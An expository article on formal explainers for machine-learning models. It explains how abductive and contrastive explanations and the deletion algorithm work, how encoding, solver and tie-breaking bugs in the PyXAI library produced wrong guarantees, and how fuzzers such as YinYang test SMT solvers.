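# Correctness of explanation software: how a correct algorithm can be implemented incorrectly, and what testing and proof can establish

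## What a formal explanation claims and where software can break it

People usually cannot follow, step by step, how machine-learning models such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees make predictions. An explainer is a program that takes such a model and one input, say a loan application the model rejected, and outputs an explanation of the model's prediction for that input. Most explainers in wide use estimate how much each feature of the input (income, age, past defaults) contributed. Formal explainers, also called logic-based explainers, are designed to give a stronger result, a mathematical guarantee that the values of a few named features are enough to fix the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

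Researchers prove that guarantee for an algorithm, but users receive the output of code that implements it. The code translates the trained model into constraints, passes them to a solver (a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetic constraints has a solution) and converts the solver's answers into a list of features. A bug at any of these steps can make the guarantee false, and a user can't tell a wrong list from a right one by looking at it. Marques-Silva (2026), one of the field's founders, said in *Trustable Explainable AI*, an invited talk at a conference on solvers, that formal guarantees "only matter if the implemented explainers can be validated for bugs".

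### Sufficient sets, abductive and contrastive explanations

A classifier takes features numbered 1 to m, each with its own domain of possible values, and assigns a class to every combination of values. F is the set of features, 𝔽 is the set of all combinations (the feature space), and κ is the function the classifier computes. An explanation concerns one input v and its prediction κ(v).

*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has four features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the prediction is the value of x₃. If x₁ is 0, the prediction is 1 when x₂ or x₄ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (0,0,1,1), for which the classifier predicts 1 because x₁ is 0 and x₄ is 1.

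A sufficient set, also called a "weak abductive explanation", is a set of features whose values, kept fixed, force the same prediction whatever the other features are. In the example, {1,2,4} is sufficient because x₁ = 0 selects the second rule and x₄ = 1 satisfies it. That argument doesn't use feature 2, so {1,4} is also sufficient. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The set {1,4} qualifies, because fixing only x₁ = 0 allows (0,0,1,0) and fixing only x₄ = 1 allows (1,0,0,1), both of which the classifier labels 0. The set {3,4} is a second abductive explanation. When x₃ and x₄ are both 1, the prediction is 1 whichever rule applies.

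Abductive explanations answer "why this prediction?", while contrastive explanations answer "why not another one?" by giving a minimal set of features that can be changed to change the prediction. In this example, {4} is a contrastive explanation because switching x₄ to 0 gives (0,0,1,0) and the prediction 0. The other is {1,3}, because changing x₁ or x₃ alone leaves the prediction at 1, but changing both gives (1,0,0,1) and the prediction 0.

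Marques-Silva's talk states the two underlying conditions as formulas. A set X is sufficient if

∀x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

and changes to a set Y can alter the prediction if

∃x ∈ 𝔽: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

The sufficiency formula begins with "for all", and the formula for change begins with "there exists". An abductive explanation is a set X that satisfies the sufficiency formula while no proper subset of X does. A contrastive explanation is a set Y that satisfies the formula for change while no proper subset of Y does.

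To check that a sufficient set X is minimal, it is enough to test removing each feature on its own, rather than checking every proper subset. Adding a feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, because fixing more features only shrinks the range of inputs to consider. So if any proper subset of X were sufficient, X minus some single feature would be sufficient too. Marques-Silva (2022) uses this test in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, where X is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A set of twenty features then needs twenty tests instead of about a million.

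Every abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. In the example, {1,4} and {3,4} each share a feature with both {4} and {1,3}. The sets must overlap because if changing only features outside X can flip the prediction, then X is not sufficient for that prediction.

Two groups independently arrived at equivalent versions of these definitions in 2018 and 2019, and the definitions are still used. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) applies the abductive definition to boosted trees, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) applies it to neural networks whose features range over intervals of real numbers.

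LIME and SHAP, the best-known non-formal explainers, rank features by importance, but neither ranking implies that any set of features fixes the prediction. LIME samples inputs, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs and reports the coefficients. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the worth of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the features, and the worth of a set of features is the model's average output when those features keep their values. SHAP approximates these scores by sampling. The 2022 survey mentions a non-formal explanation that fitted a declined loan application and an approved one equally well.

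Even exact Shapley scores do not measure sufficiency. For the four-feature example, with all 16 inputs equally likely, the exact scores of features 1 to 4 are 1/24, −1/12, 1/8 and 7/24. Feature 2 occurs in no abductive or contrastive explanation, yet its score is twice as large in magnitude as that of feature 1, which occurs in both kinds. Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables and found that 61.72% of them have at least one input for which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, attribute this to the use of average outputs and propose scores built on sufficient sets instead. A SHAP user could fairly reply that an average was never meant as a guarantee, but the difference matters for testing because a single input can disprove a claim of sufficiency but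 not a score of 7/24.

### The deletion algorithm

To compute an abductive explanation, a program first restates the sufficiency formula as a search for a counterexample. X is sufficient if every input that agrees with v on X gets the same prediction, so the solver searches for an input that agrees with v on X but gets a different prediction. A result of "sat" means that such an input exists, while "unsat" means that there is none and X is sufficient.

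The standard procedure, the deletion algorithm, makes one such query per feature:

1. Start with W, the set of fixed features, equal to all of F.
2. Take the next feature i and ask the solver whether some input agrees with v on every feature of W except possibly i, and has a different prediction.
3. On "unsat", drop i from W for good. On "sat", keep i.
4. When every feature has had its turn, output W.

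On the example, in the order 1 to 4, the run goes as follows.

| Query | Values held fixed | Free features | Answer | Counterexample | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₂=0, x₃=1, x₄=1 | 1 | unsat | none | drop 1 |
| 2 | x₃=1, x₄=1 | 1, 2 | unsat | none | drop 2 |
| 3 | x₄=1 | 1, 2, 3 | sat | (1,0,0,1) | keep 3 |
| 4 | x₃=1 | 1, 2, 4 | sat | (0,0,1,0) | keep 4 |

The output {3,4} is correct. If the algorithm tests feature 3 first, the query returns "unsat", the algorithm drops the feature, and the run ends with {1,4}, which is also correct. Two correct explainers can therefore return different explanations for the same model and input.

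The difficulty of each query depends on the model. A single decision tree needs no solver. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024), a later survey, works through an example in which the program only has to find a path through the tree that is compatible with the fixed values and ends in a different prediction. For random forests and boosted trees, the problem is computationally hard in theory, but solvers usually succeed. Large neural networks remain difficult, and much recent work is limited to explanations that hold only within some distance of the input.

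### One wrong answer at a time

Suppose the solver has a bug and returns exactly one wrong answer during the run. There are four queries, so there are four cases.

A false "unsat" at query 3 makes the algorithm drop feature 3. Query 4 then checks whether the prediction can change with no features fixed. It can, so feature 4 stays and the output is {4}. A user would conclude that x₄ = 1 is enough to guarantee the prediction. The input (1,0,0,1) refutes this because x₄ is still 1 but the prediction is 0. A false "unsat" at query 4 instead produces the output {3}, which is also wrong, as (0,0,1,0) shows.

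A false "sat" at query 2 makes the algorithm keep feature 2, which it should have dropped. The remaining queries correctly return "sat", and the output is {2,3,4}. This set is sufficient, which is the guarantee most users care about, but feature 2 is redundant. This is the milder failure, but it can still do harm. If feature 2 recorded an applicant's sex, the explanation would wrongly suggest that sex played a part in the decision.

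A false "sat" at query 1 is unusual because it still leads to a correct explanation. The algorithm keeps feature 1, drops features 2 and 3 because x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 1 already force the prediction, and keeps feature 4. The output {1,4} satisfies the definition of an abductive explanation, so checking it against that definition won't reveal the solver's error. The bug remains and can produce a wrong explanation for another input or feature order.

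A program that checked the solver's counterexamples could still catch this error. A solver that returns "sat" normally also returns the counterexample it found. At query 1, a counterexample would need x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1. Only (0,0,1,1) and (1,0,1,1) fit, and the classifier predicts 1 for both, so running either through the original model would have exposed the false "sat". An "unsat" answer comes with nothing similar to test unless the solver also writes a certificate, a record that a separate program can use to check the answer.

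In general, one false "unsat" permanently destroys sufficiency, because no subset of an insufficient W is sufficient and the algorithm never puts a feature back. Every correct answer after that is "sat", which makes the algorithm keep the feature it is testing. The final list can therefore be long and look plausible without being sufficient. False "sat" answers cannot make W insufficient. At worst, they leave redundant features in.

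### What the proof takes for granted

The deletion algorithm has a short correctness proof, which assumes that each query returns "unsat" exactly when no input in 𝔽 agrees with v on the fixed features and gets a different class. W starts with every feature, so it is sufficient. The algorithm drops a feature only after an "unsat", so W stays sufficient throughout. The final W is also minimal. For any feature i that remains, the query that tested dropping i found a counterexample that agreed with v on every feature then in W except i. Later steps only removed features from W, so the same counterexample agrees with v on every feature in the final W except i, and i is not redundant.

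Nobody disputes this argument, but it is about a mathematical set W and queries whose answers are assumed to be correct. A running program has to answer those queries correctly, and it can fail to do so in any of five layers of its construction.

The specification is the precise statement of what a correct output is, including which inputs count. The sufficiency formula ranges over the entire feature space, including combinations that never occur in practice. Suppose that in the data behind the toy classifier, x₃ is always 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If the specification admits only inputs that follow this rule, {4} becomes sufficient and the supposed error is the right answer. For models that predict a number, the specification must also define how large a change in the output counts as a different prediction; the 2024 survey leaves that as a parameter. In *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal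 Explainers”*, a reply to a bug report, the developers of the explainer PyXAI conceded an error in a tie-breaking rule but attributed many of the other reported faults to a disagreement over the definition of an explanation.

The next step is to encode the trained model as constraints that a solver can process. Besides the feature variables, an encoding usually needs auxiliary variables and one variable for the predicted class. For an encoding to be correct, Marques-Silva requires that, for every input x, at least one assignment to the auxiliary variables satisfies the formula with the class variable set to κ(x), and that no assignment satisfies it with any other class.

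Each half of the condition guards against a different failure. If the formula has no solution for some inputs, even a correct solver will return "unsat" when the only counterexamples are among those inputs. In the toy run, an encoder that mistakenly excludes all inputs with x₁ = 1 changes the output to {4}. If the formula permits a wrong class for some input, the solver can find false counterexamples, and redundant features stay in the explanation. An encoding that replaces an input's correct class with a wrong one violates both halves.

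Such a slip can be as small as omitting one condition when encoding a neural network. The 2022 survey encodes a network with two inputs and a single neuron, which predicts 1 when max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) is above zero. Solvers for linear constraints cannot take the maximum directly, so the encoding writes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 as t − s, where t and s are non-negative and t is the neuron's output. It also adds an on-off variable that forces either t or s to be zero. Without this condition, the formula still looks sensible, but for the input (0,0) the solver may set t = 1 and s = 1.5, whose difference is −0.5 as required, and conclude that the network predicts 1 when it actually predicts 0.

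That encoding treats t and s as real numbers, but trained models run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. For example, suppose a model predicts 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.3 and 0 otherwise. For the input (0.1, 0.2), the exact sum is 0.3, so the prediction is 0. In standard double precision, the sum is 0.30000000000000004, so the prediction is 1. A valid proof about the exact model can therefore reach a conclusion that is false for the model people use. Some solvers also round internally, so the mismatch can come from the solver as well as the model.

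The four cases above test the solver layer. According to the 2022 survey, modern solvers for propositional logic routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses. Their speed comes from long, heavily optimised code, the kind in which bugs go undetected.

The last source of error is the code that runs the loop, builds each query, interprets the solver's reply and prints feature names. It can fail to restore a feature after a "sat", or count features from 0 where the rest of the program counts from 1, so that a correct {3,4} reaches the user as {2,3}, which is not sufficient. Time limits can cause subtler errors, because a query that runs out of time returns neither "sat" nor "unsat". Treating the timeout as "sat" risks leaving a redundant feature in the explanation, while treating it as "unsat" risks a false guarantee.

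These layers make up the trusted base of a formal explainer, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold and that nothing else checks. The wrong answer {4} could come from a lossy encoding, a faulty solver or a mishandled timeout, and under a narrower specification it would be correct. So the output alone seldom shows where the fault lies. Proving one layer correct doesn't show that the others are correct, since even a perfect solver can return a wrong answer if the encoding is bad.

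### What a single input can settle

An abductive explanation combines two claims, that the set is sufficient and that nothing in it is redundant. One is much harder to check than the other.

Two inputs prove that neither feature in {3,4} is redundant. The input (1,0,0,1) keeps x₄ at 1, but the model predicts 0, so feature 3 has to stay. The input (0,0,1,0) keeps x₃ at 1, but the model again predicts 0, so feature 4 has to stay. Anyone can verify this by running the model twice, without a solver or any knowledge of how the explainer works. In general, one input per feature is enough, and the deletion algorithm finds these inputs as the counterexamples that come with its "sat" answers.

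Sufficiency is a claim about all inputs that share the fixed values. Only four inputs have x₃ = x₄ = 1, so a person can check them all. With 30 free yes-or-no features there are more than a billion inputs, and with even one free real-valued feature they can't all be listed. Random sampling is likely to find a counterexample only if counterexamples are common. If one input in a billion is a counterexample, a million random samples would probably miss it.

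A contrastive explanation reverses which half is easy to prove and which is hard. One input, again (1,0,0,1), proves that changing features 1 and 3 can alter the prediction. The claim that no smaller change would do covers every input reachable by changing only one of those features. Changing feature 3 alone never alters the prediction if and only if {1,2,4} is sufficient, and changing feature 1 alone never alters it if and only if {2,3,4} is sufficient. In the toy example, checking each condition takes one extra input, because every feature has only two values. If feature 1 were an income, the claim about feature 1 would cover every possible income.

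What it takes to refute a claim is the mirror image of what it takes to prove it.

| Claim | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| {3,4} is sufficient | a check of all inputs with x₃ = x₄ = 1 | one such input with prediction 0 |
| No feature in {3,4} is redundant | one input per feature | a proof that a smaller set is sufficient |
| Changing features 1 and 3 can alter the prediction | one input | a proof that no such change does |
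| No smaller change than {1,3} alters the prediction | a proof for each smaller set | one input |

Testers can refute a false sufficiency claim with only the model and one well-chosen input, and anyone who can run the model can check the result. Redundancy is harder to demonstrate. To show that feature 2 is superfluous in {2,3,4}, a tester has to show that {3,4} is sufficient on its own. For a model of realistic size, that means relying on a second solver and a second encoding, which have their own trusted base.

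## The bugs found in the explainer PyXAI and its authors' reply

In November 2025, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*. They tested PyXAI, a publicly available Python library for explaining decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, by checking its output against the definitions above. Some of its abductive explanations were not sufficient, and many explanations were redundant. In their reply, PyXAI's developers conceded the tie-breaking error and disputed most of the rest.

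### What PyXAI promises

PyXAI comes from CRIL, a computer science laboratory in Lens, France. It explains the predictions of decision trees and random forests trained with the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, and of boosted trees trained with XGBoost or LightGBM, which are also widely used. In a random forest, each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. A boosted model adds up a number from each tree, and the total decides the prediction. Many explanation tools use only a model's outputs, but PyXAI uses the trees themselves. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues say this makes the tool's explanations faithful to the model.

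In PyXAI's *FAQ*, the developers promise that every input that meets the conditions in an abductive explanation gets the same class, and that reversing all the conditions in a contrastive explanation changes the class. Unlike the output of LIME or SHAP, they write, "a PyXAI explanation is really an explanation". PyXAI's README file describes a failure as two inputs sharing an explanation but getting different predictions. In the same file, the developers credit Marques-Silva, Huang and Ignatiev, three of their later critics, with exposing misconceptions about tools such as SHAP.

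The promises are about conditions on features rather than the features themselves. Each node of a decision tree tests a yes-or-no condition on one feature, such as whether a petal is longer than 2.45, and PyXAI turns each distinct condition into a Boolean variable. An example tree on PyXAI's *Concepts* page classifies iris flowers from four measurements using eight conditions, so each flower is represented by eight yes-or-no values. An explanation is a selection of those values. Forests use far more conditions. In PyXAI's *Theories*, a 100-tree forest for credit card applications has 14 features and 1,378 Boolean variables.

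Huang and colleagues used feature-based definitions. They counted insufficient abductive explanations separately from sufficient but redundant ones, and counted contrastive explanations that included more features than necessary. They also published small counterexamples for random forests and boosted trees.

### The tied vote

A forest with an even number of trees can split its votes equally between two classes, so it needs a rule for ties. PyXAI's code implemented the rule incorrectly, so some explanations were wrong.

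The smallest forest that can tie has two trees. Suppose one votes for the value of x₁ and the other for the value of x₂. Suppose the model resolves ties to class 0, but the encoding counts them as class 1.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Votes | Model's prediction | Prediction in the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

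The model predicts 1 only when both features are 1, but the encoding describes a model that predicts 1 when at least one of them is 1.

To explain the input (1,1), the deletion algorithm might begin by freeing x₂. It asks the solver for an input with x₁ = 1 and class 0. The input (1,0) qualifies, but the encoding wrongly gives it class 1, so the solver returns "unsat" and the algorithm drops x₂. Next it frees x₁ as well. The solver finds (0,0), so the algorithm keeps x₁. The output is {x₁}, meaning that x₁ = 1 guarantees class 1, but running the model on (1,0) gives class 0. The correct explanation is {x₁, x₂}. Both of the solver's answers were right for the formula it received.

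For the input (0,0), the model predicts 0, and x₁ = 0 is enough to guarantee that because class 1 needs both votes. The same error makes the encoding assign class 1 to (0,1), so the solver wrongly reports that input as a counterexample and the algorithm keeps x₂. The resulting explanation {x₁, x₂} is sufficient but redundant. A tie-breaking error therefore produces false guarantees for one class and redundant explanations for the other, and some of the redundancy that Huang and colleagues counted could have come from the bug that the developers admitted.

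A simple safeguard is to check that the encoding and the model give the same prediction for the input to be explained. This check would expose the error for (1,0) and (0,1) but miss it for (1,1), where the predictions agree and the explanation is still wrong.

The developers wrote that the insufficient explanations did not look frequent and would probably become rarer in forests with more trees. This is plausible, because the bug produces a false "unsat" only when every counterexample is a tie (the solver still finds those with a clear majority), and ties become less likely as forests grow. If each tree voted independently and was equally likely to choose either class, ten trees would tie about 25% of the time and a hundred about 8%. But real trees are not independent, and a guarantee covers every possible input, so a tie can make the guarantee false even if that input never occurs in the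 data.

The PyXAI documentation shows how to check an explanation of a random forest by hand, by listing every way to complete the free variables and the votes of all the trees. The forest in that example has three trees, and an odd number of trees cannot tie in a two-class vote, so no test on such a forest could reveal the tie-breaking bug. The 100-tree credit card forest could tie. PyXAI had included unit tests, small automatic checks of individual functions, since version 1.0.0, but they did not catch the bug.

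### Features or conditions

The developers' main objection is that Huang and colleagues tested PyXAI against the wrong specification. They illustrate the difference with a forest that makes a positive prediction when

(A > 5 and A ≤ 30) or (A > 5 and B = 0).

A is a patient's age, B is 1 if the patient has had a specific vaccine, and a positive prediction means that the patient can have a certain medication. The patient is 25 and unvaccinated, so A = 25, B = 0 and the prediction is positive.

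When explanations are sets of features, the only abductive explanation is {A}. Fixing the age at 25 satisfies the left half of the formula whatever B is. Fixing B = 0 is not enough, because an unvaccinated three-year-old gets a negative prediction. The set {A, B} is sufficient, but B is redundant.

If we treat conditions as the unit, three facts describe the patient: older than 5, not older than 30, and unvaccinated. There are now two minimal sufficient sets. "Older than 5 and not older than 30" forces a positive prediction regardless of vaccination, and "older than 5 and unvaccinated" forces one even for a patient of 60. Neither condition in the second set can be dropped, because a vaccinated 40-year-old and an unvaccinated three-year-old each meet one of the conditions and get a negative prediction. But the second set mentions both A and B, so a test based on features classifies it as redundant.

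| | Explanations by feature | Explanations by condition |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | A = 25 | A > 5 and A ≤ 30; or A > 5 and B = 0 |
| Contrastive | change A | make A ≤ 5; or make A > 30 and B = 1 |

The developers argue that the conditions are more useful. A doctor who learns only that the model approved the medication because the patient is 25 has no reason to object. The condition "older than 5" shows the doctor that the model would also approve it for a six-year-old, which is a fault in the model if children must not have this medication.

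They make a similar case for contrastive explanations. "Change A" is correct in the sense that some other age changes the prediction, but it gives no hint of which one, and 26 would not work. The conditions specify what has to change. A 25-year-old cannot become five, but can wait and get vaccinated. (The developers put the wait at five years. Strictly it is longer, since A > 30 is still false on a 30th birthday.)

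Their definition also has the same structure as the feature-based one. In the example, each condition-based abductive explanation shares at least one condition with each contrastive explanation, just as feature-based abductive and contrastive explanations share at least one feature.

The critics accept that this kind of explanation is legitimate. The developers point out that some of the critics have published work on making explanations as general as possible and on using background knowledge about which inputs can occur. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva said that explanations can use comparisons other than "equals", and traced the idea to a 2021 paper by the four people who tested PyXAI. He also cited the PyXAI study to show that public explainers can have bugs.

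### Which errors survive a change of definition

An insufficient abductive explanation is wrong under both definitions. If a set of conditions forces the prediction, any input that keeps the original values of the features in those conditions also meets the conditions and gets the same class, so those features are sufficient. Therefore, if the features are not sufficient, the conditions are not either. The developers attributed these cases to the tie-breaking bug rather than to a difference of definition, which could not explain them.

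Redundancy does not carry over in the same way. The explanation "older than 5 and unvaccinated" is minimal as a set of conditions but redundant as a set of features. PyXAI's documentation contains no guarantee about the smallest possible set of features, so a high rate of redundancy by that measure is not evidence that PyXAI violates its documentation. The rate is still useful to someone who wants to know which features the prediction depends on.

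Contrastive explanations are harder to judge, because the result depends on an option that the user may not have turned on.

### The theory that links the conditions

Questions about the same feature are not independent. An income of at least 30 is also at least 20. If the solver treats "at least 30" and "at least 20" as unrelated Boolean variables, it will consider applicants who earn at least 30 and less than 20. PyXAI can add constraints, which its developers call a "domain theory", to rule out such combinations.

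Their *Theories* page shows the effect on a loan applicant, Alice, who earns 18,000 a year and has not repaid a previous loan. The model has two trees. One always votes to grant the loan, and the other votes to grant it if the applicant earns at least 30,000, or earns at least 20,000 and has repaid a previous loan. Alice gets one vote for and one against, and the model refuses her because the corrected rule assigns ties to class 0.

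With the theory off, PyXAI returns a single contrastive explanation, which changes the answer to "at least 30,000?" to yes but leaves the answer to "at least 20,000?" as no. No income fits both answers. With the theory on, it returns two explanations, one in which Alice earns at least 30,000 and one in which she earns at least 20,000 and repays the loan. The developers call the result without the theory incorrect.

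The practical harm to Alice is limited. The impossible explanation appears on screen as "f1 < 30", the condition to reverse, and raising her income to 30,000 would get her the loan. But PyXAI apparently returned only the explanation with the fewest conditions, so she saw an impossible change to one condition and not her other option, a possible change to two.

With three trees the advice can be false. Suppose one tree votes to grant the loan if income is at least 30,000, another if income is below 20,000, and a third if the applicant has repaid a loan. Two votes are enough. An applicant who earns 18,000 and has repaid nothing gets one vote and is refused. Changing the income alone cannot help, because no income satisfies both income trees. The only contrastive explanation is to repay the loan. With the theory off, the solver can treat "at least 30,000" as true and "at least 20,000" as false,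 which wins both income votes. The explainer then outputs the advice to earn 30,000. An applicant who followed it would gain one vote, lose another, and be refused again.

The abductive explanation of the same refusal has a milder fault, since it is redundant but still sufficient. That the applicant has repaid nothing is enough for a refusal, because at most one of the other trees can vote in favour. With the theory off, the solver finds the impossible applicant as a counterexample, and the explainer adds "income below 30,000" to rule it out. Turning off the theory never makes an abductive explanation insufficient, because it only adds impossible inputs to the search. If the search finds no counterexample among all these inputs, there is none among the possible ones. A contrastive explanation, however, depends on an input that gets a different prediction, and it is false if the only such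 input is impossible.

Impossible inputs are less of a problem for a single decision tree. If all its branches are reachable, any path that an impossible input takes is also open to some possible one. With several trees, an impossible input can take a combination of paths that no possible input could. Both of the contrastive examples that the developers dispute come from models with several trees. In the random forest example, Huang and colleagues reported a false contrastive explanation about feature 1, based on the condition x₁ ≤ 6.5. The developers say that with the theory on, PyXAI instead returns a correct one about feature 7, based on x₇ ≤ 0.411. The false explanation in the boosted-tree example also disappears.

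### Whether the switched-off theory is an excuse

The developers say that users should take the theory into account, which would mean that Huang and colleagues tested a wrongly configured program. But the theory is off by default. According to PyXAI's *Explaining Module* page, the function that creates an explainer has an optional argument for the types of the features, which defaults to "None", and supplying it activates the theory. The sample code in the FAQ omits this argument, as does the code in the README, which computes a contrastive explanation for a single decision tree.

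The impossible explanations are correct under one of the developers' own definitions. PyXAI's *Contrastive Reasons* page defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of an input's conditions such that the remaining conditions no longer force the prediction. The formula treats the forest as a function of Boolean variables, and the advice to the loan applicant satisfies it if those variables can take any combination of values. The FAQ, however, says that reversing the conditions changes the classification. Users will take this as a claim about inputs that can exist, and for the three-tree forest that claim is false whatever the settings. The explanation is therefore wrong even if the user left an option off, but the option shows that the fault lies in the default setting and the sample code rather than in the method that the developers intended people to use.

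For numerical features, PyXAI could avoid the problem without the user's help. It already stores the feature, the comparison and the threshold for every condition, so it can compare thresholds such as 20 and 30. By default, it already merges overlapping conditions before printing them.

Categorical features are different because machine-learning programs often split a feature such as colour into separate yes-or-no columns for red, green and blue. Exactly one of these columns must be "yes", but the numbers in them do not show this, so the user has to specify the rule. A tester who ignores it could also make the opposite mistake and refute a good explanation with an object that is both red and green.

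The reply does not establish how many of the reported discrepancies are real errors. The developers say that using their definitions "changes the picture a lot", but they give worked examples, not a new count. An explanation reported as redundant in the original results could be minimal by PyXAI's definition, or it could have an unnecessary condition because the theory was off or because of the tie-breaking bug. To separate these cases, someone would have to repeat the experiment with the fixed version and the theory on, then test whether each explanation stays sufficient when one condition is removed. Until then, the original rates of redundancy do not measure how often PyXAI fails at its own task, and the reply does not show that such failures are rare.

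Users cannot confirm that an explanation is correct with the library's own checking functions. In PyXAI's *Class Explainer*, the developers explain that the function for checking a sufficient set tries 50 random inputs by default, and they warn that its answer may be wrong. It would almost certainly reject {x₁} in the two-tree forest, where half the inputs with x₁ = 1 are counterexamples, but it would probably miss a rare counterexample. Users could also check PyXAI against a separate explainer, but only by comparing individual explanations. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) compares a new explainer with PyXAI on the average number and length of their explanations for random forests, and those averages could match even if particular explanations were wrong.

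### Fixes, and a fault that came from XGBoost

Version 1.1.1, with the corrected tie-breaking rule, came out on 20 January 2026, according to the release list on piwheels' *pyxai* page. With the correction, the developers published three scripts that rebuild the study's tied vote and two disputed contrastive explanations. Anyone can rerun the scripts on later versions to see whether the faults have returned.

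Four months later, on 21 May, version 2.0.0 corrected an error with a different cause. In PyXAI's *Release Notes*, the developers report that predictions and explanations were wrong when users ran the library with XGBoost versions newer than 1.7.3. XGBoost had changed how it stores the base score, a starting value that it adds to the output of the trees. PyXAI's code for reading the base score had worked with the older format.

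In regression, where the model predicts a number, XGBoost adds the base score directly to the total. In classification with two classes, the base score is a probability p, and XGBoost first converts it to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). A program that ignores the base score therefore still gets the right answer when it is 0.5, because the logit is zero, but not when it is 0.2, because the logit is about −1.39.

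This can produce a false guarantee even in a model with only two small trees. Suppose one tree contributes +1 if x₁ = 1 and −1 otherwise, the other contributes +0.6 if x₂ = 1 and −0.6 otherwise, and the model predicts class 1 when the total is above zero. The base score is 0.2, but the explainer fails to read it and uses 0.5 instead.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sum of the trees | Total with the base score | Model's prediction | Explainer's prediction |
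|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.6 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0.4 | −0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | −0.4 | −1.79 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) | −1.6 | −2.99 | 0 | 0 |

For the input (1,1), the explainer finds that x₁ = 1 is sufficient because it incorrectly computes class 1 for (1,0), which the model assigns to class 0. This is the same wrong answer as in the tied vote. The prediction for the explained input is again correct, so it doesn't reveal the error.

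The error affects other tasks differently. PyXAI explains a regression by finding conditions that keep the prediction within an interval the user chooses. If the explainer leaves out a base score of 10, every prediction it computes is off by 10, and the real predictions may fall outside the interval. With more than two classes, XGBoost adds the base score to each class's score. If it adds the same number to all of them, their order does not change, and an explainer that leaves it out still predicts the same class as XGBoost.

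The same PyXAI code that gave correct results with XGBoost 1.7.3 gave wrong ones after the user upgraded XGBoost. Any test or proof of PyXAI's own code would have assumed a particular meaning for the number PyXAI read from the model file, and the upgrade changed that meaning. A test result for an explainer therefore applies to a particular combination of versions, and a user who upgrades one of the libraries needs to run the tests again.

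A useful test compares the explainer's predictions with those of the original library on many inputs. PyXAI has a function that returns its own prediction for any input, so the comparison needs only a few lines of code. This test would have had a good chance of exposing the base-score error, which affected predictions as well as explanations. Agreement on predictions is weaker evidence about the explanations, because a separate part of the program, written in C++, computes them. The developers had to make sure both parts applied the base score correctly.

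Version 2.0.0 also corrected how PyXAI handles discrete feature values in LightGBM models, and it fixed the tool for building models by hand, which had wrongly shared information between separate models. On PyXAI's *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers in Python* page, the developers warned that version 2 was not yet fully available and asked users to install version 1 until then. They list the base-score correction only under version 2, so anyone using version 1 to explain XGBoost models should stay with XGBoost 1.7.3 or older.

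## Random testing of solvers and what a passed test shows

The bugs in PyXAI were in the code around the solver. Solvers also have bugs, and an explainer has many chances to encounter them because it queries its solver once per feature. Fuzzing, which means automatically running a program on many generated inputs, uncovered most of the recorded wrong answers from solvers.

Explainers use SAT, SMT and MaxSAT solvers. A SAT solver handles formulas made of yes-or-no variables, which are enough to encode a random forest. An SMT solver also handles arithmetic, text strings and other data types. The best known SMT solvers are Microsoft's Z3 and CVC4, which its developers have since replaced with cvc5. A MaxSAT solver looks for the best solution rather than any solution. It must satisfy every hard clause while minimizing the total weight of the soft clauses left unsatisfied. An explainer for boosted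 trees can use a MaxSAT solver to find the highest score that a rival class can reach while certain features stay fixed. If that score is too low to win, those features are sufficient.

### How a fuzzer recognises a wrong answer

Generating millions of formulas is cheap, but each test also needs a test oracle, something that tells the tester what the right answer is.

The most direct way to get a test formula with a known answer is to choose the solution first. If a generator picks x = 3 and y = 5 and then writes only constraints that these values satisfy, the formula has a solution, and a solver that answers "unsat" is wrong. STORM, presented in *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), builds satisfiable formulas to catch such errors. A fuzzer can also start from an existing formula with a known solution, change it at random, and keep only the changes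 that leave the solution valid.

Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, fused pairs of formulas whose answers they already had. Take "x > 0 and x > 1", which x = 2 satisfies, and "y < 0 and y < 1", which y = −1 satisfies. Their tool, YinYang, introduces a new variable z that stands for x + y, so that z − y can replace x and z − x can replace y. It makes the replacement in some places and not in others:

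x > 0 and z − y > 1 and z − x < 0 and y < 1

The old solution still works, with z = 1, so "unsat" would be wrong. But the solver can no longer treat the two halves as separate problems. When the researchers joined the original pairs behind 50 reported bugs without this mixing, only 5 of the bugs reappeared.

Fusing two unsatisfiable formulas takes more care. "x > 0 and x < 0" has no solution, but replacing the second x gives "x > 0 and z − y < 0", which does. YinYang therefore adds the constraint z = x + y, which forces z − y to equal x again. It also joins the two formulas with "or", so that the solver has to refute both. The fused formula is then unsatisfiable, so a solver that answers "sat" is wrong.

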